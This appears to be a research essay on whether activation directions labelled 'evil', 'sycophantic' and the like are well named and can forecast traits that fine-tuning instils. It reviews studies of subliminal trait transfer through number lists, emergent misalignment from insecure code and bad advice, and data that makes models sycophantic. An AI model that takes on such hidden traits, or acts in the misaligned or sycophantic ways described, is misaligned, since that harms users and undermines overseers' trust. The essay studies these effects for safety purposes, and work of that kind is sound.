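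The hypothesis can't explain all the results. Hadley and Gultepe also froze the model and trained a single vector on the numbers, with no animal word to fix its direction. This vector transferred the preference even better than LoRA did when the numbers came from steered teachers, but it failed when they came from prompted teachers. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found the same pattern in other models. They recovered vectors close to the teacher's from steered data, even for phrases such as "AI is superior to humans", but their preliminary attempts on prompted data failed. If a prompted teacher differed from the original model by one "loves cats" direction, training a vector should have been able to recover it.

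This failure might be due to the token positions at which the vectors were applied. The trained vectors acted on every token, whereas Blank and colleagues usually added theirs only while the model read the prompt. A system prompt changes activations at many layers and positions, and a vector that closely matches its effect at one position may match it poorly at another.

### A signal that the student doesn't learn

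Hu and colleagues show that prompted data do contain information about the trait, even when no student acquires it. They looked for the system prompt under which the original model best predicts the numbers. If *s*\* is the teacher's prompt, the average error under another prompt *s* is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\text{constant}+\operatorname{mean}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\right)$$

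The last term measures how much the model's probabilities under *s* differ from those under *s*\*. It is never negative, and it is zero when the prompts are the same. So with unlimited data, no prompt could fit the numbers better than the teacher's own.

Trying every possible prompt is impractical, so Hu and colleagues trained 128 artificial token vectors to stand in for the prompt. They then asked the model to put these vectors into words and kept the sentences that best predicted the numbers. In 18 of 20 attempts with Qwen2.5-7B, the recovered prompt named the right animal. The method also worked on data from two Llama models whose students had hardly changed. When the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the table of token embeddings, those students acquired the preference too.

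The effect of a dataset depends partly on how someone trains on it, so even a perfect reading of the numbers could give the wrong forecast for a particular training run. Hadley and Gultepe report that Llama-3.1-8B learned prompted preferences almost completely, while Hu and colleagues saw very little change in the same model, even at the most effective learning rate they tried. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent or when they trained all the weights, but Morgulis and Hewitt found transfer from steered teachers under both conditions.

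Hu and colleagues also used data closer to ordinary fine-tuning, following a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues. From 740,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers, they selected 25,000 in which a "sycophantic" system prompt most increased a small model's preference for the chosen answer. According to Aden-Ali and colleagues, pairs selected this way look unrelated to the prompt. Training on them made all five tested models more sycophantic, including four that were not used to select the pairs. Since the effect also occurs in unrelated models, it probably depends less on one model's accidental connections, and the data might contain something that a "sycophantic" direction can detect.

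### A projection close to zero

None of these studies projects number lists from a sycophantic teacher onto a "sycophantic" persona vector. If someone did and found a projection difference near zero, it would be little evidence against the label, because a correctly named vector and a wrongly named one would probably both give that result. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiment, the steering vectors had produced the patterns in the numbers, but the activations still didn't reveal which vector was responsible.

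A projection near zero would not show that the data are harmless, because a student model can acquire a strong preference from lists whose activations show no sign of it. Such a result would count against a label only if the same measurement had already detected other teachers' traits in similar data. Even if "sycophantic" is the right name for a direction, projecting data onto it won't necessarily identify every dataset that makes a model sycophantic.

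## What does a failed forecast show?

Most failed forecasts are ambiguous, not only those made from number lists. Someone who forecasts a trait from a projection difference assumes that the label is right and that nothing is wrong with the direction, the layer, the training or the scoring. If the forecast fails, any of these assumptions could be wrong.

### One prediction, many assumptions

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction takes further assumptions about the instruments and the circumstances. A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers blamed an unseen planet and found Neptune. When Mercury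 also strayed, they blamed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

A forecast with a trait direction relies on at least six assumptions, and a different test isolates each.

| Assumption | Test that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| The direction is well estimated | Extract it again from fresh prompts and compare the two vectors |
| The layer is suitable | Repeat the forecast at other layers, then confirm the best one on new datasets |
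| The trait lies along one straight direction (linearity) | Fit a straight-line and a more flexible predictor to the same activations and compare them on new datasets |
| The training method doesn't change the result | Train on the same data with LoRA at several ranks and with full fine-tuning |
| The outcome measure detects the trait | Score models known to have the trait, and add a second measure |
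| The label is right | Hold everything else fixed and try directions with rival names |

A failed forecast is much more informative about a label if the other five assumptions have already been checked. In an invented example, a researcher is 70 per cent confident in the label and 90 per cent confident in each of the other assumptions, independently. The forecast has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding if all six are true and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. A failure lowers the researcher's confidence in the label only to about 51 per cent. If the researcher had already confirmed the other five assumptions, the same failure would lower it to about 13 per cent.

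### The same data with two training methods

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt describe a case where the training method determines the outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 examples of insecure code from Betley and colleagues, using either LoRA of rank 32 or full fine-tuning, and then asked each model eight questions unrelated to code. A judge found 3.4 per cent of answers misaligned after LoRA and 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. The difference held up over four training runs of each kind, and other learning rates and longer training didn't make the fully fine-tuned models much more misaligned.

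Drake and Eberstadt did not forecast these rates from the training data, but their result limits how accurate any such forecast could be. Both models started from the same weights and trained on the same examples, so the dataset has only one projection difference on a given direction. A researcher who used it to predict a rate of misalignment would predict the same rate for both models and be wrong about at least one of them, even if the direction had a perfect label.

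The rate of misaligned answers also varied with the rank of the LoRA, falling from 10.4 per cent at rank 1 to 1.3 per cent at rank 64, with one training run at each rank. Models trained at higher ranks replied in code more often, which could have hidden misaligned prose, but the rate among coherent prose answers also fell, from 15.8 to 3.1 per cent. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, the rate did not exceed about 2 per cent at any rank.

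Drake and Eberstadt think a low-rank LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate habit, so it uses the misaligned persona the model already has. They think full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the habit separately. To support this, they measured how the model's error on the training data changed as they pushed its activations along the misalignment direction. Before training, a push towards misalignment reduced the error on insecure code, but after full fine-tuning it made almost no difference.

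However, full fine-tuning produced plenty of misalignment on three datasets of openly bad advice, so it is not safer in general. The table shows how explicitly harmful a rater found each dataset, how much a push along the direction changed the finished model's training error, and how many answers were misaligned.

| Training data | Explicit harm | Effect on training error | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
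| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

How harmful the data look is a poor predictor of misalignment, with a rank correlation of only 0.2. The effect on training error ranks all four datasets correctly. But a random order would be correct one time in 24, each misalignment rate comes from one training run per starting model, and measuring the effect requires a model that has already finished training. The measurement helps explain the differences in misalignment but can't yet be used to screen data.

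Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code lies closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B, but they can't measure this. So a training method that makes a forecast fail in one model may not make it fail in another.

### Steering away from a trait and getting more of it

Another result in the same paper looks worse for the label. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice with full fine-tuning, and steered it away from the misalignment direction during training. An average of 24.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned over three runs without steering, and the average rose to 49.7 per cent with steering (51.2 per cent in one run). When they steered with random vectors of the same length, 15.5 to 19.4 per cent of answers were misaligned.

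The label may be backwards, but a correct label can also explain the result, because the weights can compensate for steering during training. Suppose fitting the medical advice requires a projection of 3 onto the misalignment direction. If steering subtracts 2 throughout training, the weights have to learn to add 5, and the model keeps a projection of 5 when the steering stops. If steering adds 2 instead, the weights have to learn to add only 1. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Chen and colleagues used this second kind of steering to prevent models from acquiring traits. If compensation explains the result, steering towards the misalignment direction while training on the medical advice should lower the rate.

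Removing a direction after training avoids the problem, since the weights can no longer adapt. In a 32B model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent, while removing a random direction left it near 22 per cent. The direction therefore contributes to misalignment, as its name suggests, at least in the larger model.

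Drake and Eberstadt conclude that keeping a model away from the direction during training works for data with hidden harm, such as insecure code, and can backfire for openly harmful data, such as harmful medical advice. But their experiments don't show that the type of data caused the difference, because the interventions also differed. With the insecure code, they removed the activations' component along the direction at every step. The misalignment rate among coherent prose answers was then 2.0 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent when they removed a random direction. With the medical advice, they subtracted a fixed amount, which changes in the weights can offset much more easily. The two experiments also used different training methods and model sizes. Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing a subspace during training on openly bad advice, which suggests that the type of intervention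 may matter more than the type of data.

### Was the direction any good?

Some directions are poor from the start, and this is often visible in the activations used to extract them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Even vectors that worked on average had no effect on some questions and the wrong effect on others. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed the same way and when the activations for the two answers were further apart along the vector.

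Extracting a vector again from other prompts may not help. Braun tried seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, they gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and the vectors tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours. Braun attributes this to some behaviours not lying along a straight line in activation space, which would make linearity the false assumption. The label could also be too broad. If the examples of "risk-taking" include both gambling and blunt criticism of one's boss, their activation differences will point in different directions even if the model represents each behaviour along a straight line.

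Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared several such measures across six models and 38 datasets. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here **v** is the steering vector, and each Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations on one side of the comparison. In the two-number example used to introduce persona vectors, the trait-showing activations were (4, 7) and (6, 5), the trait-suppressing ones were (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the vector was (3, 4). Its squared length is 25 and the total variance on each side is 2, so the ratio is 25 / (2 + 2) = 6.25. If the activations were three times as far from the same means, the vector would be the same but the ratio would fall to about 0.7.

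Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability as how fast the model's preference for the intended answer rose with steering strength, on questions not used to extract the vector. The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall, and at 0.74 after they allowed for differences between datasets or between layers. They also created artificial activations with a known true direction, and the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the extracted vector matched that direction. A researcher whose forecast fails should therefore calculate the ratio before doubting the label, since a low value suggests a badly estimated direction.

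A high ratio doesn't support the label. The ratio detects random noise, but with real prompts it would miss a second feature, such as melodrama, that always accompanied the trait. The artificial data didn't test for this, because only the true direction differed systematically between the two sides. The steering results are also limited to multiple-choice questions.

### Traits without a usable vector

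A researcher can also fail before making any forecast, as Zeng and colleagues found when they audited 53 traits. The traits covered general character, the conduct of therapists, teaching young children and work as an AI agent. They called a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly, and "steerable" if it scored below 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by at least 10 points at the strongest setting. A trait was "intractable" if it started below 70 and rose by less than that, or if the standard method gave no usable vector.

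| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without "evil" | 18 | 29 | 5 |

"Evil" is missing from the second row because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples. Without them there was no direction to label, so the refusal is not evidence against any label. A vector that exists but has no effect is a different kind of failure, and counting both as "intractable" makes the category hard to interpret.

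The researchers averaged the increase over all the layers they tried, typically five, which can also hide a vector that works. A trait that rose by 40 points at one layer and not at all at the other four would have an average increase of 8 and count as intractable. The best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so anyone who used one model's best layer in the other could easily mistake a bad choice of layer for a bad label.

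When Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b with an "evil" vector from an amoral version of the model, some refusals remained. They appeared in the model's written reasoning, which flagged that the output was heading towards harmful content and then changed course. A forecast could fail in the same way if training moves the model along the direction but its reasoning still stops the behaviour. Scoring the reasoning and the final answer separately would show this. The outcome measure can matter even without such reasoning. Nadaf found a difference between datasets in the model's probabilities but not in the judge's ratings of its answers.

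### What happened with gender bias in word embeddings

Researchers faced a similar problem with word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed list of numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) built a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", and measured how far occupation words lay along it. As with persona vectors, the direction got its name from the words used to build it. They also proposed removing the direction to reduce bias. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that stereotyped words still clustered together afterwards, so the direction didn't contain all the bias, even if "gender" was a good name for it.

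In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias measured in embeddings predicts bias in the applications built on them, as many researchers had assumed. They used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares average cosines between lists of words. It can show, for example, that male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. They did not use a gender direction, though they suggested testing a measure based on one.

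Researchers raised and lowered the bias in many word embeddings, then trained systems on them to detect hate speech or to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system might wrongly take "she" to be the nurse. Across hundreds of trained systems in English and Spanish, no correlation between the embeddings' score on WEAT, a test of bias, and the bias of the trained systems held in all conditions.

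The pattern of failures is more informative than the overall result. On the pronoun task, the correlation was moderate and positive for embeddings made with the word2vec method but absent for those made with fastText. For English hate speech detection, measured by the share of hate speech a system caught, the correlation was positive when the researchers altered finished embeddings and negative when they altered the text used to train them. As in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, the result depended on how the researchers made the change.

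Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the outcome measure tested a different kind of gender bias from the embedding measure. One of the WEAT lists concerned school subjects (boys and maths, girls and the arts), while the pronoun task concerned occupations, and an embedding could have one bias without the other. They therefore took the words for the embedding measure from the datasets used to test the applications. They found moderate to high correlations for some application measures but little or none for others, so the mismatch had caused some of the failures but not all.

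Later work on language models remains divided. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that bias carries over from a model to its applications when researchers use the same measure for both. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes earlier evidence as mixed, with weak correlations in some studies of fine-tuning and stronger ones in some studies of prompting. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports another negative result and says that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

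*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) offers another reason for the failures. Simple linear detectors of bias worked perfectly on counterfactual texts, which were written to differ only in the group they concern. On realistic text, they ranked a biased example above an unbiased one only 55% to 75% of the time. Persona vectors could have the same weakness, because the prompts that produce them are designed to make a trait obvious, while ordinary training data may show it only faintly.

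These results showed that "gender bias" was too broad a name for what a particular list of words measured, though they did not prove that the word "gender" was wrong. A failed forecast with an "evil" vector might similarly justify narrowing the label, perhaps to "gives reckless advice", rather than dropping it.

### When the label is to blame

A researcher who can always blame another assumption will never have to give up a label. Blaming an assumption is reasonable if it leads to a test that could fail, as the search for Neptune could have. If the researcher blames the choice of layer, for example, the forecast should succeed at another layer on datasets that weren't used to choose that layer. If it fails there too, the researcher can no longer blame the choice of layer.

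Repeated failures are much stronger evidence against a label when the setup changes between them. In the earlier example, one failure lowered confidence in the label from 70 to 51 per cent. A second failure with exactly the same direction, layer, training method and scoring would lower it only to 49 per cent, because any other assumption that was wrong in the first test would probably be wrong again. If the other assumptions could go wrong independently in the second test, confidence would fall to 32 per cent. After five failures in all under those conditions, it would be about 4 per cent.

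To count against a label, a failure also has to be specific to that label. If every direction fails on a group of datasets, the datasets or the outcome measure are probably at fault. The label "evil" is in more doubt if an "evil" direction fails to forecast cruelty while other directions forecast it well from the same data. The false-facts experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues partly fits this pattern, since their dishonesty and manipulativeness vectors ranked the two versions of the data better than their "evil" vector did. That result would be stronger evidence if it recurred at other layers and with other training methods.

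The risk-taking directions of Kocielnik and colleagues come closest to a failure that counts against a label, although the researchers were steering models rather than forecasting the effects of training. The directions failed to change how four models played games, whichever of five methods was used to build them. They were not too weak, because they changed the models' questionnaire answers, and steering could change play, because directions built from the models' own choices did. "Describes itself as a risk-taker" is therefore a better name for the directions that failed than "risk-taking".

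## What does a successful forecast show about the label?

A success can be as ambiguous as a failure, because a direction with the wrong name may still forecast the right behaviour. For an "evil" direction, the argument from forecast to label runs as follows:

1. Researchers fixed the direction and the layer without using the outcomes.
2. The direction forecast cruel behaviour in settings where nobody mentioned evil.
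3. It did so better than rival forecasts that don't use the direction.
4. It forecast cruelty better than it forecast other traits.
5. So "evil" is a good name for the direction.

Nobody seems to have established all four premises for a single direction. Each premise rules out one way a misnamed direction could succeed, such as by responding to the word "evil" or detecting bad behaviour in general. Even if all four held, the conclusion could still be false, because the direction might represent a feature that accompanies cruelty and no other trait.

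### Does it matter that the forecast came first?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from being built to fit it (accommodation). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought a theory couldn't predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought it didn't matter whether the hypothesis or the data came first. In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason is what makes it stronger.

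Elie Zahar and John Worrall judged evidence by its use-novelty instead of its timing. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory. Astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit long before Einstein explained it, but the orbit was still use-novel for general relativity if, as Zahar held, Einstein didn't use it to construct the theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), Worrall denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

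Researchers could test a label on fine-tuning runs that finished a year ago, provided that nobody had used the results to choose the prompts, the layer or the name. Registering a forecast in advance doesn't help if the researchers had already adjusted the extraction prompts until the direction correctly ranked the datasets used in those runs.

Worrall also explains what evidence can support when researchers have already used it to work out part of a theory. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes support that wavelength only if there is independent reason to accept the wave theory, and they don't support the theory itself. If physicists then use the same wavelength to correctly predict the result of another experiment, that result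 supports both the wavelength and the wave theory.

Like the wavelength, the layer of a trait direction can be chosen to fit the data. Suppose researchers try 28 layers on ten datasets, and layer 20 forecasts cruelty best. This result supports the claim that layer 20 is the right one if the direction represents evil, but it hardly supports the label "evil" itself. If layer 20 then forecasts cruelty on ten new datasets, that result also supports the label.

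A record of successes can support untested labels. Patrick Maher imagined someone who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses. We would trust their next prediction far more than a guess by someone who had only watched those tosses, because the successes suggest a reliable method. Similarly, if researchers had used the persona-vector recipe on 24 traits and 20 of the labels had passed every test, they would have some reason to trust the label on a 25th. A single success picked from many attempts would give them almost no reason to trust it.

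Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. How severely a forecast tests a label depends on which alternative the researcher is considering. Ranking twenty datasets correctly is a severe test of whether a direction labelled "cruelty" is just noise, but it may not test at all whether the direction instead represents something that always accompanies cruelty.

Mayo also warns against searching through many correlations. One study compared infants' experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits, such as nail-biting. It covered so many pairs that some would probably have correlated by chance. Researchers who test many persona vectors against many outcomes could also find correlations that are due to chance.

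Researchers name some directions only after seeing what they do. Beckmann and Butlin describe how one team compared a misaligned model with the original and found that a "toxic persona" direction differed most. That comparison can't severely test the name, because the team used it to find the direction. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the direction sometimes revealed misalignment caused by a training procedure before the team's sampled test questions did. This evidence is use-novel if the team didn't use those procedures to find the direction. However, it fits "evil" as well as "toxic persona", since both names lead to the same forecast.

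### Would "direction 17" forecast as well?

The main objection to the argument is that the calculation doesn't use the name. A projection difference depends only on the numbers in the vector and the activations. If researchers renamed the "evil" direction "direction 17", every projection and correlation would stay the same, so the forecast's accuracy can't support the name.

Researchers use the label to decide which behaviour to forecast, even though the calculation would be the same if the direction were called "direction 17" instead of "evil". Someone who knew only that a dataset had a high projection difference on direction 17 couldn't tell whether training on it would make a model crueller, vainer or worse at chess. They would have to train some models to find out, and a name based on the results would be an accommodation of those results. With the label "evil", they know to measure cruelty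 before anyone has trained a model.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) shows how much a name can contribute to a forecast. Smolin and Wilder asked models about uncertain cases in three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease and identifying the werewolf in a party game. They used 500 cases per area and asked 16 questions about each case. Depending on the question, the model had to give a probability, make a decision or respond to a bet. They inferred one hidden number *z* for each case from some of the answers, then used it to predict the others.

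As Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number can encode any behaviour at all if the formulas connecting it to the answers are flexible enough. They therefore used formulas that treat *z* as a degree of belief. When the instructions tell the model to act if the probability exceeds a threshold *τ*, the formula is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{act})=\alpha+\beta\left[\operatorname{logit}(z)-\operatorname{logit}(\tau)\right]$$

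where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). For example, let *α* be 0 and *β* be 3. A model with a belief of 0.6 should then act 96 per cent of the time if the threshold is one third, but only 11 per cent of the time if it is three quarters.

A bet at given odds also implies a threshold, as does a statement of how much worse one mistake is than another. Smolin and Wilder could therefore fit the formula to two of these kinds of question and predict the answers to the third. They could also predict answers in an area left out of the fitting. The R² of these predictions was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the most capable models, but the predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Someone who knew *z* only as "variable 17" could not have written the formula for a new kind of bet, because the formula compares *z* with a probability. The study counters the objection, but it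 doesn't support any trait label because it involved no activations or character traits.

The label "evil" implies that cruelty should change more than other traits, though it doesn't imply anything as exact as a betting threshold. Suppose researchers train a model on the dataset with the highest "evil" projection difference and score it on 24 traits, including cruelty. They subtract each trait's usual change after fine-tuning from its observed change and put the results on a common scale. If the label had nothing to do with the direction, cruelty would show the largest change about one time in 24.

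Researchers can make the test harder by hiding the names of several directions. With eight directions and eight outcomes, a colleague who sees only numbered directions pairs each one with a different outcome so that the correlations are as high as possible overall. The researchers then reveal the names. If the names were arbitrary, the colleague would match one of the eight correctly on average, and four or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Renaming the "evil" direction "direction 17" doesn't change the forecasts, but exchanging its name with that of the "sycophantic" direction would worsen the result of this test.

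A successful forecast would support each label only over the other labels on the list. If "vengeful" described a direction better than "evil", the test would not show this unless it also measured vengefulness.

### Keeping the definition out of the score

The argument could become circular again if the judge that selected the responses for extraction also scores the trained models, since a judge that scores melodrama as evil would do so both times. Comparing 24 traits doesn't solve the problem, because the error would raise the "evil" scores in particular and put "evil" at the top of the list.

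Measuring what a model does, such as how much money it takes from another player in a game, avoids the shared error because melodramatic wording can't raise the measurement. Someone still has to decide that taking the money is evil, but any test of a label requires such a decision.

A model's description of itself would be a poor substitute for such counts. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of narrowly harmful data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and reported being misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. If researchers measured the outcome by asking models about themselves, a direction that correctly forecast harm would seem to have failed on the models that called themselves aligned.

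Some traits, such as sarcasm, are hard to count, so researchers need raters who don't know which label is being tested. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) gives a judge a target word and a related "near-miss" word, and the judge rates whether steering has moved a text from the near-miss concept to the target. Its instructions forbid rewarding a text just for mentioning the target. Including the near-miss word is a good idea, but the prompt identifies which word the researchers want to see. Researchers could instead give the judge both words in random order, without identifying the target. Human raters could also compare answers from the original and the trained model, then choose from a list of 24 words the one that best describes the difference.

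### Evil or theatrical villainy?

A commenter on an online forum has suggested that the "evil" direction represents theatrical villainy instead. The commenter's reason is that the texts used to derive it sound like someone enjoying playing a villain, whereas actual evil people mostly talk like anyone else.

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well language models play villains. The models did worst with characters who had to be deceitful, hypocritical or manipulative, and better with characters driven by arrogance or ambition. The persona-vector method prompts a model to play an evil character, so the model's "evil" responses may contain plenty of arrogance but little convincing deceit.

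In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the features that control emergent misalignment. They used sparse autoencoders to find these features in four open models, and steering with single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62 per cent of cases. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These features are not persona vectors, however, and their origin doesn't determine what they represent, since a feature learned from stories about villains could still represent real wrongdoing.

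A model can also play a villain without behaving like one. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Berczi and Kim in which an assistant playing Voldemort refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the character more deeply complied. They also cite Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that convincing historical roles left a model's representations of truth largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment changed them more broadly. Dung and Thormann (2026) warn that researchers use "roleplay" in different and possibly contradictory senses, so the rival name, "theatrical villainy", needs a definition. Here it means talking like a stage villain, whether or not any harm follows.

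The two names lead to different predictions in the following cases.

| Case | If the name is "evil" | If the name is "theatrical villainy" |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, sober advice designed to bankrupt the reader | High projection | Low projection |
| A pantomime villain's boasts, with no harmful advice | Low projection | High projection |
| A trained model splits money with a stranger by typing one number | High-projection data make it take more | High-projection data make no difference |
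| A trained model writes a birthday message | High-projection data needn't change the style | High-projection data make the message grandiose |

Typing a number is a useful test because it leaves no room for a performance. An experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose ten topics, such as debt or gardening, and write several hundred questions on each.
2. Write four sets of answers to the questions on each topic, namely harmful and theatrical, harmful and plain, harmless and theatrical, and harmless and plain. Use the same author and similar lengths throughout. This gives 40 datasets.
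3. Have raters who know nothing about the direction check that the answers are as harmful and as theatrical as intended.
4. Fix the "evil" direction and the layer, calculate the 40 projection differences, and write down what each name predicts.
5. Fine-tune several copies of the model on each dataset with the same settings.
6. Count harmful acts in tasks that allow no speech, and have blind raters score the style of the models' ordinary answers.

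The projection differences might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| | Theatrical | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| **Harmless** | 3.8 | 0.2 |

Making the answers harmful raises the projection difference by 1.2, while making them theatrical raises it by 3.6, so the direction would respond three times as strongly to theatricality as to harm. Comparing only melodramatic threats with ordinary helpful answers would have given 5.0 against 0.2, which would have counted as a success for the label "evil".

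The twenty plain datasets would be the most important test of the forecasts, because theatricality hardly varies among them. If their projection differences predict which trained models will take more money, "theatrical villainy" can't explain the success. If the direction predicts harm only when theatrical datasets are included, "evil" is probably the wrong name for it.

The result would be harder to interpret if training on harmless boasts made a model do real harm. This might happen because people who talk that way in the stories it learned from usually do harm. The direction would then correctly forecast evil conduct by detecting theatrical talk, as a barometer forecasts storms by measuring air pressure. "Theatrical villainy" would be the better name for the direction, even though "evil" would be the better name for the outcome.

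If the direction does turn out to represent mostly theatricality, researchers could extract a new one from evil and kind responses that are equally theatrical, the sort of balancing that Yuan and Vlachos suggest. If the new direction forecast harmful acts better than the old one, that would be good evidence that theatricality had made the old direction's forecasts less accurate.

### A good name without a unique cause

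Even if "evil" beat every rival, the direction might not be the only one that deserves the name, or the one that causes the model's behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a mathematical reason. For small pushes, steering with a vector **v** changes the model's scores for the next token by approximately J**v**, where J is a matrix describing how the later layers respond. If another vector **n** has no effect on those scores, J**n** is zero, and

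$$J(\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{n})=J\mathbf{v}+J\mathbf{n}=J\mathbf{v}$$

Suppose each activation had three numbers and the later layers did not use the third. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) would steer the model identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.38, so no experiment on the steered text could determine which was the real "evil" vector.

The matrix J differs from prompt to prompt, so the two vectors are fully equivalent only if **n** has no effect on any prompt. The paper's experiments don't establish that such vectors are common. The researchers added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five attributes, including formality and politeness, in two small models. Automatic classifiers gave the resulting texts nearly the same scores as texts steered with the original vectors, with an average difference of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But both sets of texts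 were steered, so the difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect.

The perpendicular vectors had large effects on the next-token scores themselves. In Qwen2.5-3B, a perpendicular vector as long as the formality vector moved the scores by 40.9, nearly as much as the formality vector itself (43.7). The shifts from perpendicular vectors were 27 to 53 per cent smaller than the gap between steering with the real vector and steering with a random one, which the paper counts in favour of equivalence. However, by Pythagoras's theorem, a model equally sensitive in every direction would show a reduction of about 29 per cent anyway. The Qwen reductions are close to that, at 27 to 33 per cent, and only the Llama reductions are clearly larger.

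*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) provides better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect. Its models learned that a made-up codename stood for something real, such as London or the operation of dividing by four. Researchers obtained one vector by training it and another by subtracting the activations for the codename from those for the real thing. In early layers, both vectors worked well on test questions but had very little similarity. Training again from a different random start also gave a noticeably different vector.

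Forecasts can distinguish some vectors that steering can't. Suppose one dataset's responses differ from the model's own by (1, 2, 5) and another's by (4, 3, 0). Their projection differences are 2.2 and 4.8 on the vector (3, 4, 0), but 5.5 and 1.8 on (3, 4, 12). The two vectors steer the model identically but rank the datasets in opposite orders, so at most one of them can give the correct forecast.

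No realistic number of forecasts can identify a unique direction. Twenty datasets give twenty activation differences, which span at most 20 of the 3,584 dimensions in a model like Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a vector perpendicular to all twenty differences lengthens the trait direction, which shrinks every projection difference by the same factor and leaves the correlation with the outcome unchanged. Infinitely many directions would therefore have forecast those twenty outcomes equally well.

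A successful forecast therefore supports a claim such as "data with a high projection on this direction make models crueller", but not the claim that this direction, and no other, makes them cruel. The same label can fit several directions, and it may fit all three of the "evil" vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted. To show that a direction causes the cruelty, researchers have to intervene on it, for example by removing it and comparing the effect with that of removing other, equally active directions.

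### What would the success show about the model?

Suppose the direction passes every test and "evil" remains the best name for it. An instrumentalist would treat the label as a tool for choosing which behaviour to forecast, and would replace it with any word that led to better forecasts. On this view the label doesn't have to be unique, since two labels can both be useful. But instrumentalism doesn't explain why the forecasts succeed, so it gives little guidance about whether they will still succeed with a new model or training method.

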